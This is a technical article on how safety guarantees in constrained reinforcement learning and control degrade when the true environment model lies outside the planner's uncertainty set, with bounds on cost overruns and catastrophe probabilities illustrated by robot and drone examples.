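# Safety guarantees in reinforcement learning and control when the true model lies outside the uncertainty set

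## What a safety guarantee promises and what it assumes

Reinforcement learning and control theory both study how a machine should choose a series of actions when the outcomes are uncertain. In reinforcement learning the machine usually improves by trial and error, often in a simulator, while in control theory an engineer usually starts from equations of motion. Researchers in both fields prove safety guarantees. Some guarantees are that average wear, fuel use or rule violations will stay within a set limit. Others are that the probability of a disaster will not exceed some small value.

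Every safety proof is about a model, a description in probabilities of how the surroundings respond to what the machine does. Nobody knows the exact probabilities, so many guarantees cover a collection of models called the uncertainty set. The guarantee applies to the real machine if this set contains the true model, the one that correctly describes the real surroundings. If the true model lies outside the set, which is called misspecification, the proof is still valid but doesn't imply that the real machine is safe.

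### The basic model

The standard framework is the Markov decision process (MDP), which operations researchers have used since the mid-twentieth century for problems such as managing stock. An MDP consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state after a given action in a given state (Grand-Clément, 2026, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*). For a warehouse robot, the state might be its position and battery charge, and an action might be a move to a neighbouring square. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier events.

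A policy is the rule that picks the actions. It can be a simple table with one action per state, or depend on the whole history and on random draws. The return is the total reward that a run collects. Some runs stop after a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. For runs that go on indefinitely, planners usually multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. Grand-Clément mentions an older interpretation of γ, in which 1 − γ is the chance at each step that the process ends and gives no further reward. Because the return varies from run to run, the usual aim is to maximise its expected value, which is the average over the runs that the policy and the transition probabilities could produce.

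### Limits on average cost and limits on probability

A constrained MDP gives each step a cost as well as a reward. The policy must maximise expected return while keeping the expected total discounted cost within a budget d. This constraint is written E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d, where cₜ is the cost of step t. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this as one of the most popular ways to write a safety requirement, partly because the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward. Lu and Yi (2026) note a practical advantage in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, which is that linear programming can solve the problem when the transition probabilities are known.

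A limit on average cost still allows rare, very large costs. If the budget is 1, a policy that costs exactly 1 on every run meets it, and so does a policy that costs nothing on 999 runs out of 1,000 and 1,000 on the remaining one. Lu and Yi give overloads and failures as examples of the rare, expensive events that an expected-cost limit does not directly control, and *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) raises the same objection.

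A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation. In Lu and Yi's version, the total cost may exceed d with probability at most δ, the risk level. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues train a humanoid robot and a small drone, and require the machine to stay inside a safe region for the entire run with probability at least 1 − δ. *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (2020) bounds the probability of ever reaching a failure state, which is the catastrophe probability when failure is irreversible.

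A limit on the risk at each time step is weaker than the same limit on the risk over a whole run. Mark and Liu (2020), in *Stochastic MPC with Distributionally Robust Chance Constraints*, limit the risk for the state at each time step. A risk level of 0.001 per step allows the risk over 100 steps to reach 0.1, because the chance of at least one violation can be as large as the sum of the chances at each step, though no larger (Boole's inequality). A planner can therefore enforce a whole-run limit of 0.001 by splitting it into 100 per-step limits of 0.00001. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* criticises earlier planners for splitting the risk evenly in this way, which makes them more cautious than they need to be.

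The two kinds of limit coincide in one case. *Risk-aware UAV-UGV Rendezvous with Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2022), about a drone that has to meet a ground vehicle, assigns a cost of 1 when the system enters the failure state and 0 at all other times. The expected total cost then equals the probability of failure, so a constrained MDP with a cost limit of δ expresses the chance constraint exactly. Mestres and colleagues caution that the two formulations are not equivalent in general. The formulations can differ when a machine can leave the safe region and stay out. Suppose it leaves on one run in 2,000 and then spends 50 steps outside. The probability of leaving is 0.0005, while the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.025. The policy therefore meets a limit of 0.001 on the probability but exceeds the same limit on the expected number of unsafe steps.

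### From one model to a set of models

All of these limits refer to one set of transition probabilities. The nominal model is the planner's single best estimate of them, and may be a table of frequencies from past data or a simulator. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) notes that a policy satisfying its constraint under the nominal model may violate it in the real environment, where the probabilities may differ.

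The robust approach requires the constraint to hold under every model in an uncertainty set. Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) define two versions in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*. In the first, the policy maximises its worst-case return over the set while keeping its worst-case expected cost within the budget. In the second, only the cost limit must hold in the worst case, and the return is an expectation under a single model. They consider the second especially useful where a change in the environment is likely to hurt constraint satisfaction more than return. The model that is worst for the return may differ from the one that is worst for the cost, which Wang, Miao and Zou (2022) had to account for in designing their algorithm in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

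For chance constraints, the uncertainty set contains probability distributions, for example of wind gusts or sensor noise, and is usually called an ambiguity set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) defines an ambiguity set as a family of probability distributions on a common space of outcomes. Mark and Liu's robust chance constraint requires the probability of staying within limits to be high enough under every distribution in the set.

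Such a guarantee carries over to the real world if the true model is in the set, because its cost then cannot exceed the largest cost in the set, which the planner has kept within d. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) explicitly assumes a known bound on the distance between the true and estimated transition probabilities. Under that bound, the worst-case value is a lower bound on the true value. Lu and Yi's safety certificate, an upper estimate of the violation probability, is likewise valid when the confidence sets contain all of the true transition probabilities.

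Many of these papers also assume that the set is rectangular, which means that each state and action has its own range of possible transition probabilities, independent of the others. They assume this to keep computation manageable. Grand-Clément shows that for general sets, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases. Rectangularity also adds models to the set. If a warehouse has one kind of floor throughout, a rectangular set still includes models in which one aisle is slippery and the next is dry. These extra models make the guarantee more cautious, but they stay within the same ranges, so the true model is still outside the set if the whole floor is more slippery than any of the ranges allow.

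### Where uncertainty sets come from

Much of the theory builds its uncertainty sets from data. Grand-Clément's simplest example includes every model whose transition probabilities lie within some margin of the observed frequencies, with a narrower margin where there are more observations. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010), a working paper from Imperial College London, uses a history of observations to derive a confidence region that contains the unknown probabilities with a chosen probability 1 − β. It then finds the policy with the best worst case over that region. That policy does at least as well as its worst case over the region with confidence of at least 1 − β.

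Transitions that never appear in the data need special care because one of them may well be fatal. Lu and Yi draw n samples for each state and action and admit every distribution within a certain Kullback–Leibler divergence of the observed frequencies. This divergence is the average, weighted by the observed frequencies, of the logarithm of each observed frequency divided by the candidate model's probability. Outcomes absent from the sample have zero weight, so the set can include models that give them some probability. The allowed divergence shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. The method still requires outside knowledge of an upper limit on how many different states can follow a given state and action.

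Engineers who train policies in simulation often describe uncertainty in terms of physical parameters instead. Mankowitz and colleagues aim for robustness over a predefined set of perturbations, and in their simulated tasks they vary parameters such as the mass of a pole that the machine must balance or the length of a walking figure's thigh. Sometimes the set is a limit that an expert chooses. Mark and Liu describe a branch of control in which the engineer states in advance the largest disturbance that can occur and plans for the worst one. They find such methods overly conservative because the worst disturbances may rarely occur.

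### How the true model ends up outside

With few observations, a confidence region can miss the true model by chance. Grand-Clément sets an exercise that shows what the confidence level covers. Suppose the data come from a fixed true model. The promise is that the true return is at least the worst case over the set. This holds whenever the set contains the true model, so the probability that it holds is at least the probability that the set contains that model. If a method's sets contain the true model for 95% of possible datasets, its promise can fail for at most 5% of them. It may fail less often, because a true model outside the set can give a higher return than any model inside it.

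A guarantee of this kind involves two probabilities: δ, the bound on the probability of catastrophe when the set contains the true model, and β, the probability that the set misses it. The second is easy to overlook. Suppose a planner certifies a catastrophe probability of at most 0.001, using a set that contains the true model with probability 0.95. The proof gives no limit in the other 5% of cases, so the proven bound averaged over both datasets and runs is about 0.051, roughly fifty times the certified figure. The overall bound is of the same order as δ only if β is about as small as δ.

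The 5% does not cover cases where the set could never have contained the true model. This happens when the structure of the model is wrong. For example, a planner might treat gusts of wind as independent from one second to the next when they actually come in bursts. Each model in the set may have sensible parameter values, but no choice of values produces a burst. It also happens when the environment changes after the data are collected. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, Sun, He and colleagues (2024) list changing conditions, adversarial attacks and the gap between simulation and reality as reasons why a policy that met its constraints in training may violate them in use. Wang and colleagues give the example of a drone that crashes because its battery runs out sooner than the training environment implied. Mankowitz and colleagues add wear and badly calibrated sensors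 to these causes.

More data does not fix misses like these and can make them more certain. Mark and Liu note that as the sample grows, their ambiguity set shrinks towards the distribution that produced the samples. If those samples came from last summer's winds, the set shrinks towards last summer's distribution and leaves this winter's further outside.

Writers use "misspecification" in more than one sense. Mankowitz and colleagues use it for any difference between the training and deployment environments, including differences that the uncertainty set covers. Decision theorists use it more narrowly. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) uses "ambiguity" only for doubt about which model in a set is correct, assuming that one of them is. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) uses "misspecification" for cases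 where decision makers fear that no model in the set is correct. It also shows that someone who judges each option by its worst case over the set, as a robust planner does, behaves exactly like someone without that fear. The narrower sense is the useful one for a safety guarantee, because a difference that the set covers leaves the guarantee intact.

### Measuring the distance

Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues define the distance from a model to a set as the distance to the set's nearest member. It is zero when the model belongs to the set and positive otherwise. The distance outside the set, ε, is this distance for the true model. Its value depends on the measure used to compare distributions, and two measures are especially common.

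Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Suppose a robot tries to drive forward. Under the nominal model, it succeeds with probability 0.90, slides sideways with probability 0.08 and stalls with probability 0.02. The true probabilities are 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. The largest difference for any event is the 0.05 difference in the probability of success, so the total variation distance is 0.05. The distance ranges from 0 to 1 and does not depend on how bad the outcomes are or how far apart they are.

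Wasserstein distance takes account of how far apart outcomes are. It is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose that in the nominal model a gust pushes a drone 10 centimetres off course with probability 0.1 and otherwise has no effect, while the true push is 30 centimetres with the same probability. A tenth of the probability has to move 20 centimetres, so the Wasserstein distance is 2 centimetres. If the true push were 11 centimetres, the distance would be only 0.1 centimetres. The total variation distance is 0.1 in both cases, because either way a tenth of the probability is on a different outcome.

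### A robot with 100 steps to complete

A small example shows how differently one error can affect return and safety. A robot earns one unit for each step it completes, up to 100 steps. At each step it has a small probability h, the hazard, of a fatal accident, which ends the run. The operator will accept an accident probability of at most 0.001 per run.

The planner's nominal hazard is 1 in a million per step, but it guards against every hazard up to 5 in a million. At a hazard of h per step, the robot survives 100 steps with probability (1 − h)^100, so the catastrophe probability is 1 − (1 − h)^100. At the worst hazard in the set, this is about 0.0005, half of the limit, so the planner certifies the robot as safe. The hazard would have to be about 10 in a million for the catastrophe probability to reach the limit.

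Suppose the figure of 5 in a million came from tests on dry concrete, but the robot is used beside a loading dock where rain blows in and the true hazard is 1 in 10,000. For a hazard h, the expected return is the sum of the chances of completing each step, (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + … + (1 − h)^100, which gives these results:

| Model | Hazard per step | Expected return | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
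| Nominal | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.995 | 0.0001 |
| Worst in the uncertainty set | 5 in 1,000,000 | 99.975 | 0.0005 |
| True | 1 in 10,000 | 99.50 | 0.00995 |

The robot's expected return is about 0.5% lower than under the nominal model, but its catastrophe probability is about a hundred times higher, and ten times the operator's limit. Both changes come from roughly one extra accident per 100 runs. An accident happens on average about halfway through a run and forfeits about 50 units, so the average loss is about half a unit out of 100. The catastrophe probability also rises by only about one percentage point in absolute terms, but this is large relative to the limit of 0.1%.

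The true model is also very close to the set. For a single step, its total variation distance from the nearest member is 0.0001 − 0.000005 = 0.000095. A short trial at the loading dock might not reveal the problem either. Under the true hazard, 100 full runs have a 37% chance of passing without an accident, and in that case every run earns the full 100 units.

The uncertainty set missed the true model because it described a different floor. Bad luck in sampling could hardly explain the miss. Accident-free operation alone would support an upper limit of 5 in a million at 95% confidence only after about 600,000 steps, or 6,000 full runs. At a hazard of 1 in 10,000 per step, the chance of going that long without an accident is about 1 in 10^26.

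When the true model lies outside the uncertainty set, existing bounds limit how far an expected cost can exceed its budget, and separate bounds limit how much the probability of a rare event can grow. How much of each guarantee still holds when the true model is only a small distance ε from the set? Is there a measure of distance for which a small ε protects against a rare catastrophe as well as it protects the return?

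## Theorems on expected cost outside the uncertainty set

If the true model lies outside the uncertainty set but within a distance ε of some member, the expected cost can exceed the budget by at most a multiple of ε that grows with the square of the planning horizon. In a long task, even a tiny ε can therefore allow an overrun larger than the budget itself.

This rests on a result called the simulation lemma. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training robots in simulation, uses a version called the telescoping lemma. It breaks the difference between two models into a sum of one-step differences.

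### Deriving the bound

Suppose a policy's expected discounted cost is at most d under every model in the set, and each step costs between 0 and c_max. Suppose also that a single model in the set has transition probabilities within total variation distance ε of the true ones at every state and action. A rectangular set contains the model formed by combining the nearest probabilities for each state and action, but other sets may not.

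In hybrid model k, the first k transitions of a run follow the true model and all later ones follow the nearby member. Hybrid 0 is the member, so its cost is at most d. As k grows, the hybrid's cost approaches the true cost, because discounting makes the remaining steps count for less. The true cost is therefore the member's cost plus the sum of the changes from each hybrid to the next.

Hybrids k and k + 1 differ only in the transition that leads to step k + 1. After it, both follow the member, so the expected future cost V(s) depends only on the state s reached by that transition. V(s) lies between 0 and c_max/(1 − γ), since no run can cost more than c_max(1 + γ + γ² + …).

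A total variation distance of ε means that at most ε of the probability goes to different states. Even if all of it moves from a state where V is zero to one where V is at its maximum, the expected future cost rises by only εc_max/(1 − γ). Discounting multiplies this rise by γ^(k+1). Adding up the changes for all k gives γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ) times the one-step rise, and so:

true expected cost ≤ d + γεc_max/(1 − γ)²

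With γ = 0.99, c_max = 1, ε = 0.001 and d = 5, the added term is 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.0001 = 9.9. The true cost may be as high as 14.9, almost three times the budget, although the model is wrong about only one transition in a thousand.

The horizon appears twice because an error can happen at any step and affect every step after it. With γ = 0.99, a run effectively lasts about 100 steps, so there are about 100 chances of a wrong transition, and each can affect about 100 further steps. The table shows how quickly the overrun grows with the horizon for ε = 0.001 and c_max = 1.

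| γ | Effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ) | Largest overrun | Largest possible cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.09 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.9 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 999 | 1,000 |

The same argument bounds the lost return. The robot with 100 steps to complete had a true hazard 0.000095 above the worst hazard in its set. An accident at the first step loses 100 units, one at the second loses 99, and so on, for a total of 5,050. The lost return is therefore at most 5,050 × 0.000095 = 0.480 units, and the actual loss is 0.478.

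### When the bound is loose

The bound is nearly exact when a single wrong transition does permanent damage. For example, a machine might cost nothing until it breaks and then cost 1 at every step forever. If its chance of breaking is about 0.00053 per step under the worst member of the set, its expected cost with γ = 0.99 is 5. If the true chance is 0.001 higher, the expected cost is about 13.2, compared with the bound of 14.9.

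If the machine recovers after one step, the bound is far too pessimistic. The future costs of any two states then differ by at most 1 instead of 100, so the same ε can add only about 0.1 to the cost. A planner can calculate this maximum difference for the models in its set and use it in place of c_max/(1 − γ).

The bound also overstates the overrun if the model is wrong only in states the policy rarely visits. If the error of 0.001 occurs only in states that take up 2% of the policy's discounted time, the 9.9 falls to about 0.2. But that 2% must be measured under the true model, which the planner doesn't know. Exchanging the roles of the two models in the derivation gives a version that uses the visits under the member, but then V is the future cost under the true model, which is also unknown.

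At the other extreme, the bound can exceed the highest possible cost. In the worked example, no run can cost more than 100, so the bound is uninformative once ε reaches about 0.0096.

### Binding constraints and slack

A cost overrun that shrinks with ε still breaks the budget, and an optimal policy usually leaves no margin to prevent one. If a policy's expected cost were below the budget, the planner could switch to a more rewarding, higher-cost policy on a small fraction of runs and still stay within the budget. Equivalently, Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005), in *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, state that a constraint with slack at the optimum can be left out without affecting the optimality of the policy. So whenever the budget affects the best achievable return, the optimal policy uses all of it, and the constraint is said to bind.

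The same is true of a planner that guards against every model in a set, provided it can choose between policies at random. Its policy has an expected cost of exactly d under the worst model in the set, so it exceeds the budget if its expected cost under the true model is even slightly higher. Under many models outside the set, the policy's expected cost is lower than under that worst model, and it stays within the budget.

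As and colleagues construct an example in which an arbitrarily small error in the simulators causes a violation of the cost budget. An agent chooses between two actions, each of which can lead to either of two permanent states. One state gives a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1 at every step, while the other has no reward or cost. In the simulators, action A leads to the costly state with probability ½ + ε and action B with probability ½. The budget equals the simulated expected cost of action A, so the agent picks A for its higher expected reward. In reality both probabilities are higher by ε, so only B stays within the budget.

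With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the budget is 50.49 and the true cost of action A is 51.48. Action A is certain to exceed the budget, but only by 2%, because the error affects a single transition. As and colleagues use the example to show a weakness of domain randomization, the common practice of training a policy on many simulated environments with randomly drawn physical parameters. A planner that guards against the worst simulator fails in the same way, since all the simulators in the example are identical.

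If ε is known, the planner can leave slack by using a budget of d − γεc_max/(1 − γ)², which guarantees that the true expected cost is at most d. In the worked example, this budget is 5 − 9.9 = −4.9, which no policy can meet. The budget is positive only if ε is below about 0.0005. Even at half that value, the planner has to halve its budget, which can reduce the return.

### Why the best policy can jump

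The discounted cost of a fixed policy changes continuously with the model, but the best policy may change abruptly. When a planner corrects its model and plans again, even a small correction may therefore produce a quite different policy.

The classical work on this question treats the constrained MDP as a linear program whose unknowns are the shares of discounted time that a policy spends on each combination of state and action. Return and cost are both weighted sums of those shares. In *Sensitivity of constrained Markov decision processes*, Altman and Shwartz (1991) used a linear program to study how the optimal value and policy respond to small changes in the transition probabilities, costs and discount factor, partly out of interest in adaptive policies, which learn the model while they operate. In *Stability and singular perturbations in constrained Markov decision problems*, Altman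 and Gaitsgory (1993) established conditions under which the optimal value and policy are stable, and also studied singular problems, in which both can jump.

The best return can jump after a tiny change in the model. Suppose a delivery robot has a collision budget of zero and can take either a shortcut with a return of 10 or a longer route with a return of 1. Under the nominal model, neither route ever causes a collision, so the best return is 10. If the true chance of a collision on the shortcut is one in a billion, the budget rules out the shortcut and the best return drops to 1.

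With a budget of 0.01 expected collisions, there is no jump. The robot may always take the shortcut until the chance of a collision exceeds 0.01. At a chance of 0.02, it can still take the shortcut on half of its runs, for an average return of 5.5. The jump disappears because the expected cost of the long way round is now strictly below the budget. Slater's condition requires such an option to exist, and many continuity results depend on something like it.

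Jumps also occur when the planner limits the long-run average cost instead of the discounted cost. A machine that never breaks has an average cost of 0. If it has any chance of breaking at each step and nobody can repair it, it will eventually break, and its long-run average cost is 1. With discounting, the cost rises steeply but continuously instead of jumping. For the breakable machine described earlier, the slope at a breakage chance of zero is γ/(1 − γ)², the same factor as in the simulation lemma. This slope grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

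Changes to the budget alone are easier to handle. Zadorojniy and Shwartz note that with one constraint, there is always an optimal policy that randomizes in at most one state, between two actions. Over a range of budgets, the planner can keep the policy optimal by adjusting only the probability of that choice, so an operator who wants more slack can often get it this way. However, this result assumes that the transition probabilities are correct, and Zadorojniy and Shwartz note that optimal policies are not, in general, continuous in the parameters.

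### Errors in the starting state

Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, examine a simpler kind of error, in which the transition probabilities are right but runs start from different states than the planner expected. In an ordinary MDP, one policy can be the best from every starting state, but this is generally not possible with a cost constraint because the budget applies to an average over starting states.

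One test case is a simulated pendulum that a motor has to hold upright above a water surface, with limits on energy use and on time spent under water. The policy designed for starts near the top breaks the energy limit under most other starting distributions. Balancing near the top takes little torque, so the policy can waste energy in all the states it rarely visits and still keep the average within the limit. The same could happen when the transition probabilities are wrong, since a constraint on the average does little to limit costs in states that are rare under the planner's model.

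Tercan and Ozay drew 100 starting distributions at random and checked whether each policy met both limits and came within 0.01 of the best possible return. The policy designed for starts near the top succeeded on 33 of them, the policy designed for all starting states equally on 51, and the policy designed for starts at the bottom on only 1. This last policy met both limits across a wider range of starting distributions than the first, but it used torque cautiously, which reduced its return.

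They also derive upper limits on the best policy's return from a new starting distribution, without solving the problem again. The most accurate limit uses the dual of the linear program, a companion problem whose solution assigns a value to each starting state and a multiplier to each constraint. The starting distribution does not appear in the dual's constraints, so the old solution still gives a valid upper limit on the return. On 100 randomly generated problems, the median gap between this limit and the true optimum was below 0.3%, even for starting distributions far from the original one.

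These limits concern the return a planner loses by not replanning. The cost overrun of a fixed policy is easier to bound. An error in the starting distribution happens once per run, so it adds at most εc_max/(1 − γ), which contains only one factor of the horizon. In the worked example this is 0.1, compared with 9.9 for an error that recurs at every transition. Tercan and Ozay leave changes in the transition probabilities to future work.

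### Bounds that use physical distance

The main bound of As and colleagues uses Wasserstein distance instead of total variation distance:

true cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL_C/(1 − γ) × average Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance is between the simulated and true next-state distributions, averaged over the simulators and over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation. L_C is a Lipschitz constant for the expected future cost, which means that two states a distance x apart differ in expected future cost by at most L_C times x. The derivation is the same as before, except that it multiplies the Wasserstein distance by L_C instead of multiplying ε by the full range of V.

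The Wasserstein bound can be much tighter. In the earlier example of the drone and the gust, the total variation distance was 0.1 whether the true push was 11 or 30 centimetres, but the Wasserstein distance was 0.1 centimetres for the 11-centimetre push and 2 centimetres for the 30-centimetre push. Suppose the model has this error at every step, with γ = 0.99 and c_max = 1. The total variation bound then allows an overrun of 990, which is useless because no run can cost more than 100. If L_C is 0.05 per centimetre, the Wasserstein bound allows an overrun of about 0.5 for the 11-centimetre push and 9.9 for the 30-centimetre push.

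The bound is small only when future cost changes slowly with position, but near an irreversible failure it changes sharply. If one centimetre separates a safe hover from a crash that costs 1 at every later step, L_C is close to 100 per centimetre. The overrun allowed for the 11-centimetre push is then about 990 again, because L_C now grows with the horizon and so brings back the bound's second factor of the horizon.

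L_C also describes the future cost in the true environment. As and colleagues acknowledge that neither L_C nor the Wasserstein distance is known in advance and that estimating them requires data from the real system.

*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) gives a bound that looks even simpler. Its policy acts on an estimate of which kind of environment it is in. This estimate, the latent context, is a short list of numbers that a neural network computes from recent experience. Han and Feng show that the expected cost is at most d + L_c·ε, where ε is the expected error in the estimated context and L_c is again a Lipschitz constant. They also show that a more cautious version of the policy meets the budget if it lowers the cost by at least L_c·ε.

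Han and Feng assume that the real environment falls within the distribution of training environments, so some value of the context describes it correctly and more data brings the estimate closer to that value. Their bound therefore covers a planner that hasn't yet identified the true model among its candidates, and ε doesn't measure how far the true model lies outside the uncertainty set. If the true model isn't among the candidates, there may be no correct value to find, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the error to shrink towards zero.

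### Where a planner could get ε

If a planner knew that the true model was within ε of its set, it could enlarge the set by ε in every direction to include the true model. The bounds above quickly give a guarantee for that larger set. An engineer can use them to work out how large an error the system could tolerate, but they don't show that the actual error is that small.

Measuring ε directly takes a lot of data. To estimate a probability of about 0.1 with a standard error of 0.001, an engineer needs 90,000 trials, and the simulation lemma requires this accuracy at every state and action, so researchers have looked for indirect methods.

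As and colleagues run several simulators with different physical parameters and add to the cost a penalty proportional to the variance of the predicted next states. The policy learns to avoid situations in which the simulators disagree. They tested it on two real robots. Their theorem shows that the penalty can cover the gap between simulation and reality, but only up to an extra term for what they call irreducible model mismatch. That term comes from an assumption that the true model is close to the average of the simulators, and adding more simulators does not reduce it. For example, if every simulator leaves out rain, their predictions may agree closely and all be wrong.

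The size of the penalty also has to be chosen. For robot trials, As and colleagues suggest starting with a large penalty on the real system and reducing it until the measured cost is close to the budget. This is sensible engineering, but it means that this crucial constant is set by testing the real machine.

In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) estimate the gap between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator with random disturbances. They cover the state space with a grid, run the simulator many times from each grid point, and compare the average result with the model's prediction. Then they fit a function to the differences and add margins for sampling error and for the space between grid points. The controller treats the resulting gap as a disturbance it has to withstand.

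In simulations of a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, a controller based on an older estimate that ignored the simulator's randomness collided with obstacles in 44 of 1,000 runs. A controller based on the new estimate had no collisions in 1,000 runs, although that result is still compatible with a collision rate of about 0.3%.

The method assumes Lipschitz constants for the model and the simulator and a bound on the simulator's variance, all of which Sangeerth and colleagues estimate from data in the case studies. The confidence level applies to one state and input at a time. It comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value. A guarantee for a whole run needs the margins to hold at every grid point at once, and the chance that at least one fails can be much higher than the chance of failure at a single point.

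The estimated gap also cannot serve as ε in the earlier bounds, because it measures only the difference between average outcomes. A gust that pushes a drone 30 centimetres left or right with equal probability has the same average effect as no gust. More fundamentally, the method measures the distance from the model to the simulator, which Sangeerth and colleagues assume closely resembles reality. They leave comparison with real-world data to future work.

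Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from a finite sample of models. They draw random candidates for the machine's equations of motion from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, and require the policy to meet a reduced budget under all of them. If the sample is large enough, at least one candidate is very likely to be within a small distance ζ of the truth everywhere. The reduction in the budget covers the remaining difference:

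reduction = ζ√d_x · T²C_max/σ_w

Here T is the number of steps in a run, d_x the number of state variables, C_max the largest cost of a step and σ_w the standard deviation of the random noise in the motion. The horizon T is again squared. σ_w is in the denominator because a small shift in the predicted position barely changes the distribution of next states when the noise is large.

For a machine with four state variables, 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 and noise of 0.1, the reduction is 200,000ζ. Keeping the reduction to 1 unit of cost requires a candidate within 0.000005 of the true model, in the units of the state. The number of candidates the theory requires also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that this number can be large but report that far fewer candidates are enough in practice.

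They write that learning safely without prior knowledge is generally ill-posed, because nobody can certify any policy as safe. They therefore assume that the true equations differ from the nominal model by a function of a certain smoothness, and that this function is below a known number B in a norm that measures both size and roughness. This places the true model inside a known class. They also assume that at least one policy is safe, with some margin, for every model that B allows at the start, which ensures that the class is small enough for the planner to do something useful.

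If B is too small, new data can invalidate the guarantee. After each run, the algorithm trims every candidate to fit within confidence bands calculated from the data and B. If the bands contain the true model, trimming never moves a candidate farther from it. But if the bands miss the true model because B is too small, trimming can push away the one candidate that was close enough for the guarantee to hold.

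## Theorems on the probability of a rare catastrophe

A small error in the model can add only a small amount to the probability of a catastrophe, but that amount may be many times the operator's limit. Over H steps, a total variation error of ε per step adds at most Hε to the probability. If a planner certifies a catastrophe probability of 0.001 over 100 steps and its model has an error of 0.001 per step, the true probability may be as high as 0.101.

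### The additive bound

The derivation follows the simulation lemma, with V(s) now standing for the probability of a catastrophe in the remaining steps from state s. This lies between 0 and 1, so replacing one transition of the nearby member with the true one changes the catastrophe probability by at most ε. A run has H transitions to replace, which gives:

true catastrophe probability ≤ certified probability + Hε

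The horizon appears once in this bound but twice in the bound on expected cost, because a catastrophe counts only once, no matter how early it happens.

A slightly tighter bound comes from considering two copies of the machine running side by side, one under each model, with their random draws coordinated so that they move to the same state as often as possible. They separate with probability at most ε per step, so they stay together for the whole run with probability at least (1 − ε)^H. The added risk is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^H, which is 0.095 in the example instead of 0.1.

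Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026) prove the additive bound in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* and apply it to a simulated drone. They train a policy on a simplified model in which the drone reaches any commanded tilt instantly. In the full model, a low-level controller brings the drone to that tilt with a lag. The total variation error at each step is at most a constant times the tracking error, which is the average gap between the commanded and actual tilt. The theorem subtracts the sum of the total variation errors from the certified probability of staying safe. If the tracking error halves at every step, the tracking errors sum to at most twice the initial one, however long the run. But each new command creates a new error, so a policy that frequently changes the commanded tilt loses more of its guarantee.

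In the simulations, the drone had to reach a point on the edge of the permitted region, and the training allowed a failure probability of 0.025. Rabiei and colleagues simulated 100 runs for each setting of the low-level controller. Runs failed only when the controller was both slow and weakly damped, and those settings had the largest tracking errors. This agrees with the theorem, but the lack of failures at the other settings is weak evidence about any one of them, since a drone with a true failure probability of 0.025 would complete 100 runs safely about 8% of the time.

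Rabiei and colleagues write that a wrong model degrades performance gracefully under limits on cumulative cost, but not necessarily under strict safety requirements. The difference comes from the size of the limit. A rise of 0.1 hardly matters to a cost budget of 5, but it is a hundred times a risk limit of 0.001. Model error can therefore matter more under a risk limit, even though the bound for probability grows more slowly with the horizon than the bound for cumulative cost. Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, make the same point about rare events in general, for which the relative error is usually what matters.

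The robot with 100 steps to complete comes very close to the bound. Its ε was 0.000095, so the bound allows the catastrophe probability to rise by 0.0095, and the actual rise, from 0.0005 to 0.00995, is more than 99% of that limit. The match is only a little worse with larger numbers. If the hazard per step is 0.00001 in the model and 0.00101 in reality, the catastrophe probability rises from 0.001 to 0.096, while the bound allows it to reach 0.101.

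A better proof therefore cannot remove the factor H, because some models do carry this much extra risk. A planner could allow for the error by certifying δ − Hε instead of δ. With δ = 0.001 and H = 100, that is possible only if ε is below 0.00001. A better guarantee requires a stronger assumption about the true model, such as that the planner's model is accurate in the dangerous states or is close to the true model in a stricter sense than total variation.

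### A current guarantee with an additive tolerance

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses the additive bound as a safety margin. Its method is a shield, software that checks each action a learning agent proposes and replaces it if it is too dangerous. The agent learns two policies at once, one for the task and one purely for staying safe. Before each step, the shield estimates the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the safe policy. If the estimate is too high, the safe policy chooses the action instead. Each step has its own risk limit, and these limits add up to no more than the limit for the whole run.

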